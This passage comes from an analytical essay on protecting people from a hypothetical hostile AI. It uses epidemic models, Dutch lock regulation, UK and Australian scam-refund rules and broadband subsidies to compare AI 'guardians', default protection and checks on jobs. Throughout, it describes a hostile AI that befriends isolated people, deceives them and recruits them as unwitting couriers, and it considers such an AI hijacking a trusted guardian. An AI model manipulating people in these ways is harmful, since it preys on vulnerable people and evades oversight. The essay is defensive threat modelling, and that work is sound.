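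The larger problem is that herd immunity protects people only from what they would catch from one another. Tetanus bacteria live in soil, so an unvaccinated gardener gets no protection from vaccinated neighbours. A hostile AI that writes to everyone directly is more like tetanus than measles. Against such an AI, 37% coverage with e = 0.9 reduces recruitment by only a third, and Joel is as likely to become a helper as he would be with no coverage.

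### Clusters of unprotected people

The herd-immunity formula also assumes that people mix at random, whereas friends and relatives often resemble one another in age, income and attitudes to technology. Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, calculated what happens when vaccinated people mix mostly with each other and unvaccinated people do the same. They measured this clustering with an index, h, which is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when the two groups never meet. For a perfect vaccine, the threshold becomes

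(1 − 1/R) / (1 − h)

With R = 1.5, the vaccination coverage needed for herd immunity rises from 33% when people mix at random to 100% when h reaches two-thirds. Above that value of h, a large outbreak is possible among the unvaccinated however few there are, and it can infect up to 58% of them. For measles, which has an R of roughly 15, an h of only about 0.07 makes herd immunity unattainable.

The Netherlands shows how this can happen. For nearly 30 years, more than 98% of Dutch children have had a first dose of measles vaccine by the age of two, but the country still had outbreaks of around 30,000 infections each in 1999–2000 and 2013–14. Munday, Atkins and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles*, used records of siblings at different schools to map the links between schools. Schools with low vaccination, many of them Orthodox Protestant or Anthroposophic,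 were closely linked through these families (h = 0.63). A simulation that included these links matched the location of cases in 2013 far better than one that assumed schools mixed according to distance.

If people without guardians were as clustered as that, the threshold in the example with R = 1.5 and e = 0.9 would rise from 37% to about 91%. *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* reaches a related conclusion about vaccines. It finds that clustering matters most in countries that are close to eliminating the disease, which implies that a national average is least informative when it is high.

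The same thing is visible in the United States, which lost its official measles elimination status in November 2026. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports 5,412 confirmed cases that year up to 12 November, 96% of them in people who were unvaccinated or of unknown status. Vaccination among kindergartners had fallen to 92.4%, a few points below the 95% target, but coverage was much lower in some places. CIDRAP's *Two new reports highlight obstacles to containing US measles outbreaks* reports that in a South Carolina outbreak with 997 cases, coverage averaged 82.5% at schools where pupils had been exposed and 91.0% at other schools.

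Clusters of unprotected people can also make recruitment harder to detect. *Notes from the Field*, by Crisp, Milton and colleagues, describes a 2025 measles outbreak in a close-knit West Texas community where many people distrusted outside institutions. Health workers held 33 vaccination clinics in the region but gave only about 275 doses in the first month. Many people interviewed wouldn't name their contacts or household members, and many cases probably went unreported. A community that rejected guardians for similar reasons would also send few reports about a recruiter. Reports from the rest of the country wouldn't help if the recruiter approached only that community.

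Clustering can help protected people while coverage is low. *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing* (2021) studied apps that warn people after contact with an infected person. When few people had the app, scattered users protected almost nobody, so the app worked better if users were clustered and could protect one another. At high coverage, scattered users also protected people without the app. If recruitment spread from person to person, a family that adopted guardians together might gain more than the same number of strangers, but it would do little for anyone outside the family.

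### Relatives, carers and colleagues

An unprotected person can still benefit from a guardian by asking someone who has one for advice. Joel might mention the parcel to his sister, and her guardian might find that the sender's business doesn't exist. This works even when the hostile AI contacted Joel directly, so it avoids the main weakness of herd immunity.

Suppose each of Joel's close friends and relatives has an independent 10% chance of hearing about the offer, checking it with a guardian and talking him out of it. If he has ten such people, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them stops him. With three people the chance is 27%, and with one it is 10%. If few of them have guardians, each person's chance of stopping him will be lower than 10%. At 5% each, the chance that at least one of ten people stops him is only 40%.

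Everyone in a household may lack a guardian. *Clustering of susceptible individuals within households can drive measles outbreaks* explores the equivalent problem for vaccines. A retired couple who share a landline and have no guardians can ask each other about a caller, but they may both believe him.

A carer who visits ten clients could use one guardian to check suspicious letters and calls for all of them, including clients whose phones can't run a guardian. Colleagues matter more for people with rare access, because another engineer is more likely than a relative to see why a stranger's questions about a server are worrying. Ofcom's public advice on scams already includes helping others stay safe. We don't know how often such help prevents recruitment.

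Protected people can help only if the unprotected person tells them about the offer. A small delivery job may seem too dull to mention, and a recruiter can ask for secrecy. Victims of sextortion may tell nobody, even if they have many friends.

Isolated people get the least shelter from protected people. They have fewer people to ask, and those people may be just as poorly protected. A relative who phones once a month might well not hear about a parcel until it has arrived. A lonely man may well ask the recruiter whether the job is safe if the recruiter has spent that month becoming his closest friend.

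## How could the gap be closed?

A lonely man who asks his recruiter for advice is unlikely to look for a guardian. Defenders could build protection into things he already uses, such as his phone, bank and messaging service. They could also give him a free guardian and send someone to set it up. Or they could leave him alone and check the job he has agreed to do.

### Locks that come with the house

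Since 1999, Dutch builders have had to fit certified burglar-resistant locks, doors and windows to get a permit for a new home. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, compared homes built before and after the rule took effect, using survey answers from 9,784 people. The annual risk of burglary fell by 26%, from 1.1% to 0.8%. Few buyers knew about the rule, so the result is probably not due to cautious people choosing safer homes.

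Residents had to do little more than close the door. Almost all builders used factory-made frames, so a change in what manufacturers sold reached nearly every new home. By contrast, Vollaard and van Ours cite evidence that advice, publicity and even subsidies for locks had little or no effect on the precautions people took.

The rule barely paid for itself, costing about €430 per home and saving about €460 over a building's life, because burglars entered the average home only once in 66 years. Most people given a guardian by default would also never need it, but another copy of a program costs less than another door. In the delivery-fee scam experiment, a conversation cost 1.5 cents. If a model can read one for the same price, screening 20 strangers a month would cost $3.60 a year. That estimate covers only a narrow filter, whereas the guardian Gwern has in mind costs $1,000 a month.

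To test for displacement, the study checked whether 57,422 people in older homes faced more burglary if their neighbourhood or municipality had many new homes. It found no clear increase, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Burglaries and failed attempts together hardly fell, so burglars seem not to have recognised the new doors, which makes the doors more like Shavell's hidden safes than his iron bars.

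Building codes work slowly. By early 2010, builders had completed about 650,000 homes since the change, in a country of roughly seven million households. People replace phones far more often than houses, so guardians could spread much faster if every new phone had one.

Guardians on smartphones can't reach everyone. According to Pew Research Center's *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides* (2026), 91% of American adults had a smartphone in 2025, as did 78% of those aged 65 and over. Current scam detection doesn't protect all smartphone owners. Perfect guardians on all their phones might stop an attacker who needs 20 helpers, but not one who needs a single courier. Phone networks could extend protection to landlines and basic phones by screening calls before they ring, and messaging services could screen every account.

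### What anti-scam laws have achieved so far

Britain has the best evidence on making companies pay when default protection against fraud fails. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the receiver's bank each pay half.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, or roughly £1 per British adult. Only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed, but that didn't matter much because the banks carried out most of the prevention.

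The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Losses from scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, more than half as much as domestic losses fell. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule began. Frontier Economics couldn't estimate how much of either increase came from fraud moving because of the rule.

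Industry critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026) complain that refunds don't stop scammers. The evaluation's findings partly counter this complaint, since fraud fell while the total firms refunded stayed the same. Another worry is that refunds make customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), reports that firms refunded 88% of eligible losses in the 18 months to March 2026, and it saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious. Some losses still fall outside the scheme, and the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

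Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is broader. In May 2026, the Australian Treasury (2026) announced that it would apply to banks, telecoms companies and key digital platforms. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) notes that fines can reach A$50 million per breach, and that the draft rules would refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. Banks want to be sure that the rules make Australia "a less, not more attractive target" (Australian Banking Association, *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework*, 2026). Most duties begin on 31 March 2027 and others are due by the end of that year, according to the financial regulator ASIC's page *Scams Prevention Framework*. It is therefore too early to measure any effect.

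Refunds wouldn't have helped Joel, because he didn't lose any money. The British rule works because victims complain to their banks and the banks have to pay. When a hostile AI recruits a courier, there may be no victim to complain until the plan has succeeded. A similar law against recruitment would have to make companies pay for harm done through their customers. It would often be hard to prove which company should have noticed the recruitment.

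### Giving guardians away

The Affordable Connectivity Program, which took $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income American households, was a large test of subsidised access. *Affordable Broadband* (GAO, 2023), a report from the US government's audit office, found that about a third of eligible households had enrolled by September 2022. In California, enrolment peaked at about 49%, according to the state utility regulator's *Home Broadband Adoption Report* (CPUC, 2025).

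The subsidy seems to have helped. The Benton Institute's *A Preliminary Evaluation of the ACP Program* found that eligible people were more likely to have home broadband than similar ineligible people. But an analysis published by the Internet Society, a nonprofit, found lower take-up in counties with more poverty, and concluded that such programmes need local resources as well as money for the bills.

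Offering free guardians might also leave coverage too low. Suppose that 60% of a million people already have guardians and the government offers free ones to the other 400,000. If 49% of them accept, coverage rises to about 80%, still below the 87% needed against an attacker who requires 20 helpers.

Funding for the broadband subsidy lapsed in May 2024, when 23 million households were using it. In a survey reported in *Leaving Money on the Table* (Horrigan, 2024), 13% of those households said they would disconnect without it. California's providers reported 25% fewer low-income subscribers four months after the last fully funded month, though some of those customers may have switched providers. Nationally, the share of the poorest households with home broadband fell only from 57% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Youngest, poorest Americans most likely not to have home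 internet*, and that drop could be chance. But the Pew Charitable Trusts report that 53% of former participants found their bills too difficult to pay and planned to downgrade.

*A Blueprint for Broadband Affordability* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that the programme ran out of money because it covered too many people. California has since started a three-year pilot with a $20 discount, according to *States Addressing Affordability* on the industry blog POTs and PANs.

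Paying $30 a month for each of 23 million households costs about $8.3 billion a year. If the price of Gwern's guardian fell to $37 a month, providing one to each of those households would cost about $10.2 billion a year. Ending the funding could also be more dangerous with guardians than with broadband. A family notices at once when its internet stops working, but a guardian that no longer gets updates may seem fine while it misses every new kind of attack.

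Some people need help setting up a guardian more than they need a discount. Digital navigators, who help people choose a cheap plan and get online, already do similar work, though ITIF (2023) notes that they lack funding, scale and reliable data. If each navigator could set up five guardians a day, 72 navigators could reach 90,000 people in a working year of 250 days. A population of a million could afford that, but the plan depends on those 90,000 people agreeing. Carers could do the same work during home visits. A library could also keep a guardian at its front desk for people who don't want their own, though these people would have to bring suspicious offers to the library.

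Under proposals for public AI, a public body would build models or run them as a service, so a guardian would be offered to the public like a library instead of sold by subscription. A public guardian would not earn commission by steering its user towards a product. But some people would trust a government with their messages even less than they trust a company, and they could still refuse it.

### Checking the job instead of the person

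Joel's lack of a guardian matters only if the parcel reaches its destination. A marketplace could check what else the same customer has ordered, and a bank could check where the payment came from. The building could refuse parcels that nobody inside was expecting. Many companies that make DNA to order already screen the requested sequences, which can work even when the customer is honest.

Unwitting helpers are hard to detect in any other way because they are honest. Joel would pass any test of his intentions, since he intends only to deliver a box and get paid. A check on the box or the customer can stop him whatever he believes. It can also stop someone who knowingly helps and has turned off their guardian.

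These checks are especially useful when k is small. If an attacker needs one courier, guardians have to cover all but about 500 of a million people. The building may have only three entrances, and defenders can guard those much more easily than they can find and persuade the last few thousand people without guardians.

British banks provide some evidence that such checks can work. A bank that receives stolen money may be serving a money mule, and freezing the account stops the mule whether or not he knows whose money it is. Before firms that received scam money had to pay half of each refund, the worst banks and payment firms received 25 to 40 times as much of it, relative to their total payments, as the best. After the rule took effect, the five worst cut their rates by 52% to 94%, Frontier Economics found. The five best improved by at most 23%, and some didn't improve at all.

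Some of the worst firms would probably have improved anyway, since extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. The pattern is still promising, because an attacker who can choose among banks will look for the most careless one, so improvements there matter most.

Identity checks can raise k. If a marketplace makes customers prove who they are, a hostile AI has to find someone who will let it use their name before it can hire Joel, so it needs two helpers instead of one. But it can then use the same name for many jobs, so the checks are mainly an obstacle at the start. They also give investigators someone to question afterwards.

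For jobs with rare access, requiring two people to approve each change has a similar effect. In the example of 300 engineers with imperfect guardians, this rule cut the attacker's chance of success from 14% to about 1%, assuming the second engineer reads the request. If the second engineer approves half of all requests without looking, the chance rises to about 7.5%.

All these checks have gaps. The stranger wrote to Joel directly, so a marketplace's screening rules would not have applied. A $25 payment looks like any other, and nobody inspects a box carried across town. The only useful check in his case may be at the destination, where staff would need a reason to be suspicious.

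### Is it easier to reach 99% or to add one good check?

In the example of a million people, of whom 1 in 10,000 is susceptible, raising coverage by perfect guardians from 90% to 99% cuts the expected number of helpers from ten to one. A check that stops nine in ten helpers when they try to do the job would have the same effect with coverage still at 90%.

If b is the share of helpers that the check stops, the expected number who succeed is

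N × q × (1 − c × e) × (1 − b)

| Protection | Perfect guardians | Guardians that stop 95% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% coverage | 10 | 14.5 |
| 99% coverage | 1 | 6 |
| 90% coverage and the check | 1 | 1.5 |
| 99% coverage and the check | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The two options are equally effective only if guardians are perfect. If guardians miss one attempt in twenty, 99% coverage still leaves about six helpers, five of whom had guardians that failed. The check also works on people whose guardians failed, so it still cuts the number of helpers by a factor of ten.

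Raising coverage from 90% to 99% means reaching 90,000 of the 100,000 people still without a guardian, many of whom have already declined one or can't use one. If only 49% of them accepted, as with broadband in California, coverage would stop at about 95%, and the AI could still expect five helpers even if every guardian worked perfectly. A check needs far fewer parties to cooperate. In Britain, 19 firms handle 95% of the payments made through the main instant payment system, few enough for a regulator to write to each one.

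But stopping nine in ten is a high standard. Only the most improved of the five worst British firms are known to have come close, and the total value of scams fell by just 21%. A check that stopped only 21% would leave about eight of the ten helpers. An attacker would also look among the firms that handle the other 5% of payments.

The check is probably more feasible when a job has to pass through a bank, a marketplace or a locked door. If an errand needs none of these, defenders have to rely on guardians and reports. Neither option is enough by itself against an attacker who needs one helper, because each still leaves an average of one helper, which gives the attacker a 63% chance of getting at least one. Using both, with perfect guardians, lowers that chance to about 10%. To get it below 5% at 90% coverage, the check would have to stop 99.5% of helpers.

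### Should adults be able to refuse?

If a few unprotected people can endanger everyone, a government might want to make guardians compulsory. The usual argument for letting adults take their own risks is weaker here, since the person who refuses a guardian may not be the one who gets hurt. But compulsory filtering would mean reading the private messages of people nobody suspects of anything. A government could also use the filter to block opinions it dislikes.

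The benefit of forcing everyone to keep their guardian on depends heavily on k. Suppose guardians stop 95% of attempts and are on by default, and 3% of a million people turn them off. The AI would get about eight helpers on average. Forcing everyone to keep their guardian on would reduce that to five.

| Helpers needed | Attacker's chance if 3% opt out | If nobody can opt out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
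| 10 | 26% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.02% | under 0.0001% |

Requiring people to use guardians makes a large difference against an attacker who needs ten helpers but almost none against one who needs a single helper, even though the single-helper attacker is the most tempting reason to require them. Leaving guardians on by default and letting people opt out would lose little protection against that attacker. The Dutch rule also left people a choice, since it required builders to fit certain doors but let residents leave them open.

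### Who would be watched?

Poor and old people are the most likely to get a subsidised guardian or help from an official. A programme to protect them could therefore leave the state or its contractors with records of their conversations, while richer people pay for privacy. British banks already decide which fraud victims count as vulnerable, and they don't agree on what that means. They applied the label in 2% to 38% of claims, depending on the firm. The label can help someone get a refund, but Frontier Economics found that potentially vulnerable customers may also face more payment checks.

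The Australian Treasury also asks, in a consultation guide, whether the draft rules strike the right balance between effective regulation and personal privacy.

One answer is to give everyone the same default guardian, run it on the person's own device and send nothing elsewhere without consent. There would then be fewer pooled reports to protect people like Joel. Checks on jobs are less intrusive in one respect, because a marketplace can examine what a customer has ordered without reading anyone's messages to friends. The marketplace would still build up a record of who did which errands, and many of those people would be poor.

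### One guardian for everybody

The easiest way to get high coverage is for a few large companies to install the same guardian on every phone. But in the earlier example, identical guardians all missed the same one message in twenty, which gave the AI about 100 helpers at once.

A check of a different kind limits the damage. If it stops nine in ten of those 100 helpers, about ten get through. An attacker who needs 20 would then have about a 0.02% chance of success instead of 5%, but an attacker who needs one would still have about a 5% chance, because ten is more than enough. The check has to work differently from the guardians, because a marketplace that screens its adverts with the same AI model may well miss the same message.

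If a hostile AI took control of a guardian that most people trusted, it could use the guardian to recruit them, which would be worse than the guardian missing a message. Companies could reduce this risk by sending each update to a small group first and keeping the old version ready to restore. Governments could require phones to accept guardians from several suppliers. A public guardian would be a useful option among these, but it would be risky to rely on it alone.

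### People without papers or bank accounts

Strict identity and payment checks would exclude some innocent people, such as migrants with expired documents or workers paid in cash because they cannot get a bank account. Losing access to ordinary marketplaces could make them easier for a hostile AI to recruit, because they would still need work and would look for it where nobody checks.

Suppose the checks push 20,000 of the million people onto a marketplace that has no checks, and none of those 20,000 have guardians. If 1 in 10,000 people is susceptible, the AI can expect two helpers there. It could expect about one from everyone else if 90% of them had perfect guardians and the checks stopped nine in ten of the remaining helpers.

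Marketplaces could accept other evidence of identity, such as a letter from a caseworker, or waive the checks for small jobs, though a small job may be all that a hostile AI needs. Putting most of the burden on customers would be fairer, so that whoever wants a parcel moved has to prove their identity, rather than the person who carries it. Joel could then take the work without showing a passport, while the AI would need to find somebody willing to let it use theirs.
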